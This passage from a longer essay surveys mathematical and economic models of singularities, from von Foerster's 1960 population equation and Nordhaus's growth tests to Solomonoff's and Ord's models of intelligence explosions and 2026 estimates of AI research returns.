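Here N is the number of people, t is the year, and a₀, k, K and t₀ are constants. If k is 1, the growth rate is proportional to the population and the curve is a hyperbola that goes to infinity at t₀.

They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had k = 0.990, K = 179 billion and t₀ = 2026.87, and the estimates typically differed from it by about 7 per cent. Since k is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half of the time left before t₀. The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November 2026, a Friday. They gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the choice of a day was partly a joke. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. They ended their paper by arguing for birth control, saying that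 people would have to cut the birth rate by about half to keep their numbers constant.

### When the population left the curve

The table compares the equation's figures for the middle of each year with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

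For three decades the equation's figures were too low. Umpleby lists a 1987 item in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still puts the population ahead of the equation in 1994, though the constants given above make the two about equal by then. The equation was 14 per cent too high in 2000 and too high by a factor of sixteen in 2025. About 8.3 billion people were alive on the predicted day.

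The growth rate fell below the curve's prediction much earlier than the population did. The predicted rate is 0.99/(t₀ − t), which is 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 3.8 per cent in 2000 and 72 per cent in 2025. The real rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. It dropped below the predicted rate in the mid-1970s, but by then the population was so far above the curve that the curve took nearly twenty years to catch up.

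This explains why writers date the failure differently. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, puts it in the 1960s, when growth began to slow. Heylighen puts it in the 1970s, according to Sandberg in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. *End of the world in 2026?* plots the number of people, and the data leave the curve around 2000.

That last source blames the missing limit on resources. Resources must limit population eventually, but they are a poor explanation of this slowdown, because birth rates fell first in rich countries, where food was plentiful. A model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg sets out, gives a better explanation. Kremer assumes that people live at a fixed subsistence income, so any improvement in technology leads to more people rather than richer ones. He also assumes that technology grows at a rate proportional to the population, because more people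 have more ideas. Together these give

dL/dt = [B(1 − α)/α] × L²,

where L is the population, B is each person's contribution to technical progress, and α measures how strongly crowding reduces output per worker. The square of L makes this a hyperbola. The first assumption stopped holding when people began to use the gains from technology to live better and had fewer children. More ideas no longer produced enough extra people to keep the loop going. Alexander suggests that AI might restore it, since money could then buy researchers directly.

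### A coming transition or a coming slowdown

People have also fitted hyperbolas to quantities other than population. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) examines several, including two lists of milestones in the history of the universe and life. The first list is by Modis and Kurzweil, and critics have questioned how its milestones were selected. The curve fitted to it gives a rate of 2.054/(2029 − t) milestones a year. The curve for the second list, by the physicist Alexander Panov, gives 1.886/(2027 − t). The first formula implies about three milestones between the start of 2020 and the end of 2026, each comparable to the Industrial Revolution or the internet. Some people might count modern AI as one, but it is hard to name the other two.

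Writers draw opposite conclusions from such dates. Some, including von Foerster, conclude that growth must slow down first, because nothing in a finite world can grow to infinity. Others take the dates as a sign of a great transition. Bellina and colleagues find this view especially in Big History, which treats the history of the universe, life and humanity as one story. Some writers in the field expect a "Threshold 9", a worldwide change in technology and evolution, and Panov has written about civilisations after the singularity.

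Bellina and colleagues think the date supports neither conclusion. The equations don't include shortages of food, energy or anything else, so they can't show when a shortage will slow growth. They also don't describe a new kind of society. The infinity depends on treating growth as continuous, whereas people, inventions and milestones come in whole numbers. The earlier hyperbola started at 1, grew continuously at a rate of 0.1x² a year and reached infinity in year 10. If the gain is instead added once a year, the quantity is only 6.1 in year 10, passes 16,000 in year 15 and stays finite in every later year.

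The example shows that the singular date can depend on a mathematical convenience, but a population that followed the yearly version would also soon exceed any real limit. The dates move as data accumulate, which is a stronger reason to distrust them. By von Foerster's reckoning, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. Another fit gave 2005 as the singular date for income per person, close to the financial crisis of 2008, but Bellina and colleagues call the match a coincidence.

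The fits also describe different processes. The hyperbola describes the number of people in the population data but the frequency of events in the milestone data, where the total number of events rises only logarithmically. Bellina and colleagues attribute population growth to interactions between pairs of people, and milestones to combinations of any number of earlier elements. Two singular dates close together are therefore weak evidence of a single underlying event.

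### Two kinds of growth explosion

Economists can say more about causes, because their models specify what produces output. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter by the growth theorists Aghion, Jones and Jones, distinguishes two types of explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on every date, while in a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a fixed date. Kurzweil's double exponential is Type I, and von Foerster's equation would be Type II if it described output. The chapter classifies Vinge's prediction as Type II, which fits badly with his 1998 remark that nothing need become infinite.

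A Type I explosion can occur if machines do all the work of producing goods, including more machines, even if none of them is cleverer than the workers it replaced. Output is then Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is their productivity. If people invest a share s of output and A grows at rate g, output grows at g + sA, ignoring wear and tear. Suppose a pound's worth of machines produces ten pence of output a year, people invest a fifth of it, and technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Output at first grows by 4 per cent a year, but A doubles about every 35 years, so growth rises to 6 per cent after 35 years and 18 per cent after 105.

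Type II needs machines to do the research as well. In the simplest version, technology, A, grows according to dA/dt = A^(1+φ), where φ measures how much existing ideas help people or machines find new ones. If φ is above zero, A becomes infinite at time 1/(φA₀^φ), where A₀ is its starting value. If φ is zero, growth is exponential, and if φ is negative, because good ideas are getting harder to find, growth slows. Thorstad and defenders of the intelligence explosion also disagree about whether good ideas are getting harder to find, but here the question applies to the whole economy.

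A Type II explosion can occur with only half the tasks in production and half those in research automated, provided that machines can replace people fairly easily and new ideas raise output strongly enough. In a note on the chapter, Charles Jones marks the last step of its proof as wrong and credits Philip Trammell with a correct one, so the result still holds.

The main objection, which Thorstad also raises, is that some tasks may be bottlenecks, both essential and hard to improve. Aghion and colleagues point out that the fastest computers sped up by a factor of about 10¹¹ between 1943 and 2016, while power stations became only modestly more efficient and face thermodynamic limits. Suppose production consists of many equally important tasks that substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of one half. If machines become infinitely productive at half of them and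 nothing else changes, output doubles and then stops growing. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that limit output "weak links". People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. He still considers it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate.

The growth rate could also rise once and then stay constant. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, compare this to the Industrial Revolution, which raised world growth from near zero to over 2 per cent a year. Such a rise would be a singularity in the broad sense of a sudden break in a trend, but it would not be either kind of explosion.

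### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, turned these ideas into tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in just under four years. The figure is arbitrary, but it is a proper threshold that anyone with the national accounts can check.

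His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves rapidly. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch from one input to the other. If it is above one, firms respond to cheaper computers by buying so many more that computers take a growing share of their costs. Eventually nearly all production comes from the fast-improving input, and growth accelerates without limit. If the elasticity is below one, the share shrinks, and even very rapid progress in computing eventually has little effect. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10 per cent a year, a Type I growth explosion begins after about 70 years. Wages soar too, although workers receive an ever smaller share of income.

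Nordhaus applied six tests to American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Close to one, and too uncertain to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rising | Peaked in the 1950s and has been slow since 1970 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
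| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising slowly | Positive, but over a century away |
| Hidden productivity gains from computing showing up in other industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

He also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods that technology improves fastest. On the whole they were not, and this slightly slowed growth. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

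The negative results are good evidence that no explosion was under way by the mid-2010s. The long waits projected from the two positive tests are less reliable. Nordhaus estimated them by extending past trends, but in his model capital's share rises faster as growth picks up, so a straight-line projection would give too late a date. His model also leaves out automated research, which could accelerate growth without any earlier rise in the share of computers. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter accepted the tests as evidence against an early singularity but thought they relied on fairly little data from a short period. Another participant still gave some weight to a rival projection by the researcher David Roodman, based on a much longer record.

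Nordhaus is less worried than Aghion and colleagues about physical limits. He calculates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. But savings in computing don't show that engineers could make similar savings in steelmaking or heating.

### The American economy in 2025 and 2026

The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4 per cent of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth (Fortune, 2025). He warned against concluding that the economy would not have grown without the AI boom. Interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have made up about half the difference.

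His estimate from November 2026 is much smaller. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one that had no data-centre boom. He finds that building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because the United States imports most of the equipment and imports don't add to GDP. The effect is about 0.6 per cent if the accompanying rise in share prices is included, which is less than four months of growth at the usual 2 per cent a year. In *What If?*, Furman cautions that this model tends to show small responses and may understate them.

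EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports a larger estimate by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. The treatment of imports may explain part of the gap. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter of 2026, imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from GDP growth as investment in computers and software added.

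Even the highest of these figures would be weak evidence of an economic singularity, because they measure spending. Building data centres raises GDP just as building railways or stadiums does. Both kinds of explosion depend on what the machines produce afterwards, which should appear as faster productivity growth. Furman sees early signs of that but calls them "debatable and not large", and leaves them out of his estimate. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, also finds small effects so far. It attributes the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and reports that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

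The American economy is far from Nordhaus's threshold. Growth could still accelerate in the next few years, since firms take time to reorganise around a new technology.

### Output without superhuman minds, and the reverse

If the singularity is defined by output, people who disagree about it can still settle whether it has happened. Von Foerster's forecast indisputably failed, whereas most predictions about superintelligence are harder to test. But a definition based on output can indicate a singularity when intelligence has not crossed the threshold, or miss one when it has.

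The economy of Guyana, a country of under a million people, grew by more than 30 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024 because oil companies opened large fields off its coast. That growth exceeded Nordhaus's 20 per cent threshold for an economic singularity, although AI did not cause it. Requiring the whole world economy to grow that fast could exclude such cases. Even then, machines of ordinary human ability could produce that growth if they did every job and built their own replacements, as in the Type I example. Good and Vinge would not count that as a singularity unless more intelligent machines followed.

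The reverse could happen if superhuman AI arrived while production still depended on slow physical work. In Aghion and colleagues' model of this case, intelligence becomes infinite by a fixed date, but output may grow only modestly if physical tasks are essential and the AI can't greatly improve them. Economists looking at GDP would see nothing unusual, even though an intelligence explosion by Good's definition would have taken place.

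Prices create a further difficulty because statisticians value goods at what people pay for them. A service that becomes extremely cheap may therefore count for very little, however useful it is. If the price of legal advice fell by 90 per cent and people used five times as much, spending on it would halve, and further improvements in it would have less weight in measured growth. A machine that proved important theorems for a few pence each would directly add only those few pence to GDP. The rest of the theorems' value would appear in the accounts only when somebody used them to make something people paid for.

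## Solomonoff and Ord: infinite capability in finite time

In some economists' models, intelligence becomes infinite by a fixed date even while output grows slowly. A few authors define the singularity as that infinity. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, defines a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a strong singularity as machine intelligence tending to infinity in finite time.

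Kendiukhov prefers the strong definition because it avoids disputes about the human level. A quantity that tends to infinity will pass any threshold, whether it is set at ten or a thousand times human capability. He concludes that a strong singularity would bring every other kind with it, but this is true only of thresholds on the same scale. His own scale is processor performance, which could in principle grow without limit while machines remained poor at much of what people do. Some scales can also reach infinity without unlimited capability. For example, the average time between a system's errors becomes infinite if it stops making them.

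In Kendiukhov's example, processor performance doubles every 18 months and must rise a hundredfold to match the human brain, which takes ten years. Machines then take over the design work, the growth rate rises in proportion to their performance, and performance reaches infinity in the model 2.2 years later. If the brain is ten times as powerful as he assumed, both dates come five years later. Under this model, the two definitions would give nearly the same date. If growth stayed exponential after machines took over, the weak singularity would still happen, but the strong one would not.

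Kendiukhov concedes that no machine can become infinitely intelligent. Sandberg lists "infinite progress" among the meanings of the singularity but says that few people, if any, find it plausible. He names one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, who predicted an infinite amount of information at the end of a collapsing universe. A strong singularity is therefore a property of an equation, and its practical importance depends on how far real growth would follow that equation before departing from it.

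### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

The classic example comes from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning theory. Toby Ord gives a simplified version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose AI programs do the engineering that makes computers faster, and they take two years to double computer speed. The programs run on the computers they improve, so after the first doubling they work twice as fast. The second doubling takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. Since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … adds up to 4, computer speed passes every finite level before the end of year 4. No chip factory could keep up with this schedule, because the tenth doubling takes about a day and a half and the twentieth takes two minutes.

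Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a more elaborate model that includes money. He assumed that the price of computing halves every four years while only people do the research, and every two years once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones. Let c be the size of the whole research community, human and artificial, as a multiple of the human part. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Both c and x start at 1. Then

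dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac, where A = (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.173.

The left-hand equation adds whatever researchers the money buys. The right-hand one makes the percentage rate of improvement in computing proportional to the size of the community. Differentiating the left-hand equation and substituting the other gives d²c/dt² = Ac × dc/dt, which integrates to

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Because of the c², the community becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R. This takes about four and a half years if a year's spending at the starting price would buy a second community as large as the human one (R = 1). It takes about 11 years at a tenth of that spending and about 21 and a half years at a hundredth, so large cuts in spending only delay the infinity.

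Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost 100 billion dollars then and 100 million dollars in 2025. If people spent ten million dollars a year from 2025, and somebody had found the right software, capability in the model would become infinite in about 2036.

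Solomonoff did not expect capability to become infinite. He warned that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and he thought the doubtful assumption here was that the price of computing would keep falling forever. He still thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. In his model, the community is only ten times its original size 14 months before the infinity and reaches a hundred times six weeks before, so even this cautious-sounding forecast depends on the equations holding almost to the end.

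### The growth equation

Most of these models are versions of one equation,

dA/dt = kA^r.

Here A is the capability of machines on some scale, k sets the pace, and r measures how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. Dividing both sides by A^r and integrating gives three kinds of solution, where A₀ is the starting level:

- If r is below 1, A = [A₀^(1−r) + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1−r)). Capability grows like a power of time, for example in a straight line when r = 0 and as a quadratic when r = ½.
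- If r is exactly 1, A = A₀e^(kt), which is exponential growth.
- If r is above 1, A = [A₀^(1−r) − (r − 1)kt]^(−1/(r−1)). The bracket shrinks to zero at T = 1/[(r − 1)kA₀^(r−1)], and A becomes infinite there.

The table shows how many years A takes to reach various levels if it starts at 1 and initially grows at 10 per cent a year.

| r | Level 10 | Level 1,000 | Level 1,000,000 | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
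| 0.5 | 43 | 612 | 19,980 | never |
| 1 | 23 | 69 | 138 | never |
| 1.1 | 21 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 13.7 | 19.4 | 19.98 | 20 |
| 2 | 9 | 9.99 | 9.99999 | 10 |

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, was surprised that setting the exponent to 2 was enough to produce a singularity. He then found that any exponent above 1 produces one. As the exponent falls towards 1, the singularity comes later but still happens in finite time. With an exponent of 1.01 and the same initial growth, it is a thousand years away, and nobody would expect any equation to describe technology for that long.

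Moravec's earlier equations produce a singularity from weak assumptions. He had supposed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, but decided this was surely too optimistic because much new knowledge only makes older knowledge obsolete. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he assumed instead that the number of computers and the power of each grow in proportion to knowledge. Total computing power is then the square of knowledge, and knowledge still becomes infinite in finite time. Growth became exponential only when he made total computing power proportional to knowledge. But none of his versions makes new knowledge harder to find as it accumulates, a possibility that critics of the intelligence explosion such as Thorstad rely on heavily.

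### Faster than exponential, but always finite

The power A^r is a convenient choice, and nothing guarantees that real research follows it. Ord replaces it with any positive function, f, so that dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small distance dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times all the way to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞.

If the integral converges to a finite number, A becomes infinite on that date. Otherwise, A is finite on every date. For f(A) = A², the integral is 1/A₀, so there is a singularity. For f(A) = A, the integral is the logarithm of A, which has no upper limit, so there is no singularity.

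The function f(A) = A log A lies between these cases. It grows faster than A, so the percentage growth rate of capability rises without limit and the curve overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which increases very slowly but without limit, so A stays finite at every finite time and there is no singularity. The logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year, A is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three, and a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros after ten. Kurzweil's double exponential is growth of this kind.

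Ord suggests one way that growth could be super-exponential without reaching a singularity. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose that each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, because researchers learn a little from one another. Their total contribution is then proportional to A log A. A little duplicated work, or a slight increase in the difficulty of discoveries, would be enough to stop the growth from being super-exponential. A small change in the other direction can produce a singularity, as Moravec found when he squared the logarithm. In equations like these, super-exponential growth without a singularity is possible but unusual.

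### Why the generations have to get shorter

In a differential equation model, every tiny gain immediately begins to produce further gains. But AI improves in steps, because somebody has to design, train and test a system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time for one turn of this loop the generation time, a term from the study of populations and nuclear chain reactions. Training alone can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

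Suppose each generation adds A² to the capability of the last, so that Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + Aₙ². Starting from 1, the series runs

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

and after ten generations the number has 209 digits. If every generation takes a year, this is astonishingly fast growth, but it never produces a singularity. Only finitely many generations fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The differential equation dA/dt = A² starts from the same level and reaches infinity at the end of year 1, when the stepwise series has only reached 2. The same reasoning applies to every function f and to any lower limit on the generation time, even a second.

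A singularity therefore requires generation times that shrink towards zero. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth generation. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite by a finite date if and only if two conditions both hold:

1. The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
2. Capability eventually exceeds every finite level as the generations continue.

The proof has three cases. If the sum of the generation times is infinite, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so capability is finite on that date. If capability has an upper limit, even infinitely many generations cannot raise it past that limit. If the sum is finite and capability has no upper limit, infinitely many generations finish before the date given by the sum, and capability passes every finite level by then.

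Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. If the generations last 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on, their total length grows very slowly but without limit, so there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies capability by 2^A. If the nth generation instead lasts 1/n^1.01 years, the lengths add up to about 101 years, and there is a singularity even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to capability. The first million generations would then take about 13 years and add about 14 units of capability. Few people would call that an explosion, although it meets the strict definition.

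Solomonoff's example, in its simplified form, passes the test because each generation lasts half as long as the one before. Measuring how quickly capability doubles is not enough to apply the test. In the series 1, 2, 6, 42, the doubling time falls towards zero even though each generation still takes a year.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take decades, such as designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. Improving the methods of initial training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around it within seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes the system good at research, so the gains would probably soon run out. This is a strong argument against a literal singularity, but it doesn't show how short a generation could become. A lower limit of one day would allow far faster progress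 than a lower limit of one year.

### How much research each improvement takes

Whether growth accelerates at all depends on whether the extra research that better AI supplies outweighs the growing difficulty of further improvements, the question that divides Thorstad and his critics. The usual model of this balance, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the economy as a whole, is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

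In studies of AI, A is software efficiency, or how much research a given amount of computing power can do. L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is ½, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If β is above zero and the number of researchers is fixed, growth is slower than exponential.

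Suppose AI does all the research. Labour is then the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it, so L = CA. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

The exponent r of the growth equation is now 1 + λ − β, so growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.1. If β rises to 0.7, r falls to 0.9 and progress gradually fades. Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, because the machines become cheaper to run but no cleverer. Machines that could also become cleverer might make faster progress, so he treats the model as something of a lower bound.

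Most researchers estimate the ratio λ/β and often call it r too. The ratio is 1.2 and 0.86 in the two examples. Both versions of r have their threshold at 1, but the ratio is easier to interpret because it is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. When the ratio is above 1, each doubling of research raises efficiency by more than the next doubling requires.

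Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares his estimate of this ratio with earlier ones by Ege Erdil and colleagues, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
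| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most central values are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate what would happen if AI took over all AI research. If the ratio stayed the same and no other obstacle appeared, progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

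*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that gains in AI capability do not yet raise AI researchers' productivity enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. Continued acceleration would require, on a rough calculation, a 15 per cent rise in productivity for each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI capability. Since coding agents appeared, the actual rise has been about 9 per cent per point, and it has been increasing. This doesn't contradict the table, because people still do part of the research today, whereas most of the table's estimates concern what would happen once they no longer did.

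Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu find that the outcome depends on whether research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it can do so easily, the condition for an explosion is still that λ is greater than β. If it can't, an explosion would require ideas to become so much easier to find as they accumulated that even a fixed team of human researchers would produce one. The evidence doesn't settle which case applies. A lot depends on whether researchers can reliably learn from small experiments what will work in the largest systems.

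### Efficiency and capability

Using a single quantity A implicitly assumes that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one, which Tadepalli considers implausible. On the usual model, for example, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, and the supply of artificial labour doesn't grow. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and the slower one determines the pace.

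He calculates how tightly the remaining human tasks limit research. If people do a share h of the tasks, even unlimited efficiency can't raise research output above 1/h^(1/(1−σ)) times what people produce alone, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks (h = 0.1) and no task can make up for another (σ = 0), output can rise at most tenfold, the limit Thorstad described. At Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61, it can rise about 370-fold. Tasks that only people can do therefore always limit output, but how severely depends on σ, which nobody has measured well.

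Tadepalli estimates how fast capability improves from METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. He then excludes the progress that came from more computing power, slightly more than half of the total. The resulting ratio for capability is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, compared with the threshold of 1.

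The ratio for efficiency is only 1.07. The work AI does with a given amount of computing power has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading laboratories have increased about 2.4-fold. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the combinations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect the published evidence. Efficiency had the lower ratio in 80 per cent of the combinations. Estimates of efficiency growth from his four sources range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year, and knowing the true figure would remove more of the uncertainty than knowing everything else in the calculation.

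Separating the two ratios is an improvement, because a high estimate of efficiency no longer counts as meeting the whole condition. It also removes the need to assume that AI already does all the research, since the condition depends on how quickly the human share shrinks. The capability figure is the weaker part of the evidence, because it rests on 96 test tasks and assumes that the longest research projects follow the same pattern. Tadepalli also leaves out computing power for experiments, and he counts an AI with better judgement than any human researcher only as a more efficient one.

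Because his model is continuous, the conditions for accelerating growth are also the conditions for infinite capability in finite time. In a model with separate generations, growth can keep accelerating under similar conditions, but capability becomes infinite in finite time only if generation times also shrink to zero. All these estimates are therefore evidence about how fast AI might improve, but only weak evidence about a singularity in the strict sense. This distinction is easy to miss because researchers use the term "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for infinite capability in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress compressed into months.

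### What measurements cannot settle

Even perfect measurements of AI progress so far could not show whether a singularity lies ahead, because whether the integral of 1/f(A) converges depends on how f behaves at levels of capability nobody has reached. Ord concludes that people can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited range unless they assume a particular formula for f outside that range.

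Suppose capability starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = 0.1A². A careful observer would measure r = 2 and expect capability to become infinite in year 10. But if the growth rate stops rising when capability reaches 1,000, shortly before that date, growth is exponential from then on, although very fast, and capability is finite on every later date. Conversely, suppose capability grows exponentially at 10 per cent a year for 69 years, until it reaches 1,000, and the growth rate then begins to rise in proportion to capability. An observer would have measured r = 1 for 69 years, yet capability becomes infinite ten years later.

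Rising growth rates are not a reliable sign of a singularity either. If a measure of AI grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and the pattern continued, the curve would be of the e^(t²) kind, which has no singularity, though many people would expect one.

Ord treats an estimate of r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against, but he would also look at whether r is rising and how far generation times can still fall. He suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times. That seems worthwhile, because companies already know how long their training and testing take, whereas estimates of r depend on a choice of scale and on several uncertain growth rates. When r is close to 1, though, even good data would help little, since in the earlier table an exponential curve and a curve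 with r = 1.1 reach level 10 only about two years apart.

### How the growth would end

Some economists reject equations with a singularity on principle. Sandberg describes a paper that ruled out exponents above 1 because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. He objects that a simplified model need not hold forever. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain infinities, and physicists use both where they work.

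Ord also thinks such an equation could hold for much of the growth in capability, but he expects it to fail in two stages, with generation time reaching its limit before capability does. He describes four phases. At first, people do the research and growth is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Then generation time reaches its minimum, and growth becomes exponential again, at machine speed. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

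To illustrate the last three phases with numbers, suppose each generation is 50 per cent more capable than the one before. The first takes a year, and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If this continued, infinitely many generations would fit into ten years. But suppose no generation can take less than a month. Generations reach that limit after about nine years and two months, when capability is some 17,000 times its original level, and capability then grows about 130-fold a year. At the end of year 10, the date of the supposed singularity, capability is about 650,000 times its original level, and growth continues at the same rate. A ceiling at a billion times the original level would begin to slow growth during the following year or so.

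Several things could set the ceiling. Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments to learn about the world and can't forecast a chaotic system far ahead. Silicon chips and neural networks may have limits well below what other kinds of hardware and software could achieve. Training data may lack what people know but never write down. An explosion could also stall early because of a weakness in the AI that started it, so two explosions could end at different levels. Ord criticises discussions that treat the final system as all-knowing or perfectly rational, since an explosion might stop far short of that.

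He also warns that a finite explosion may not be safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and the growth curve otherwise kept its shape, there would be no singularity, but each year would bring as much progress as a decade of research at the human pace.

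## Altman in 2026: the claim that the singularity has begun

Sam Altman's account of the singularity includes the prospect of a decade's worth of research in a year, which is also Ord's example of a finite but possibly dangerous explosion. Altman heads OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He and Elon Musk, who founded the rival company xAI, have said that the singularity has already begun. Neither has given a testable definition, so readers have to work out Altman's from an essay and a few interviews.

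### One smooth curve

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He thought superintelligence was close, although people still died of disease and most did not talk to AI all day. He thought the change felt undramatic because people quickly get used to each advance. Someone amazed that a machine can write a beautiful paragraph soon wonders when it will write a novel. He wrote that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve", and that the singularity "happens bit by bit".

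Altman describes three self-reinforcing loops. AI helps researchers to make better AI, which he calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" because people are still involved. The economic value of AI products also leads companies to build more data centres, which run more AI. The third loop had yet to start. If people built the first million humanoid robots in the old way, those robots could mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that produce more robots and chips. Altman is therefore describing the growth of a whole system of people, capital, chips and research, whereas Good and Chalmers considered a series of machines.

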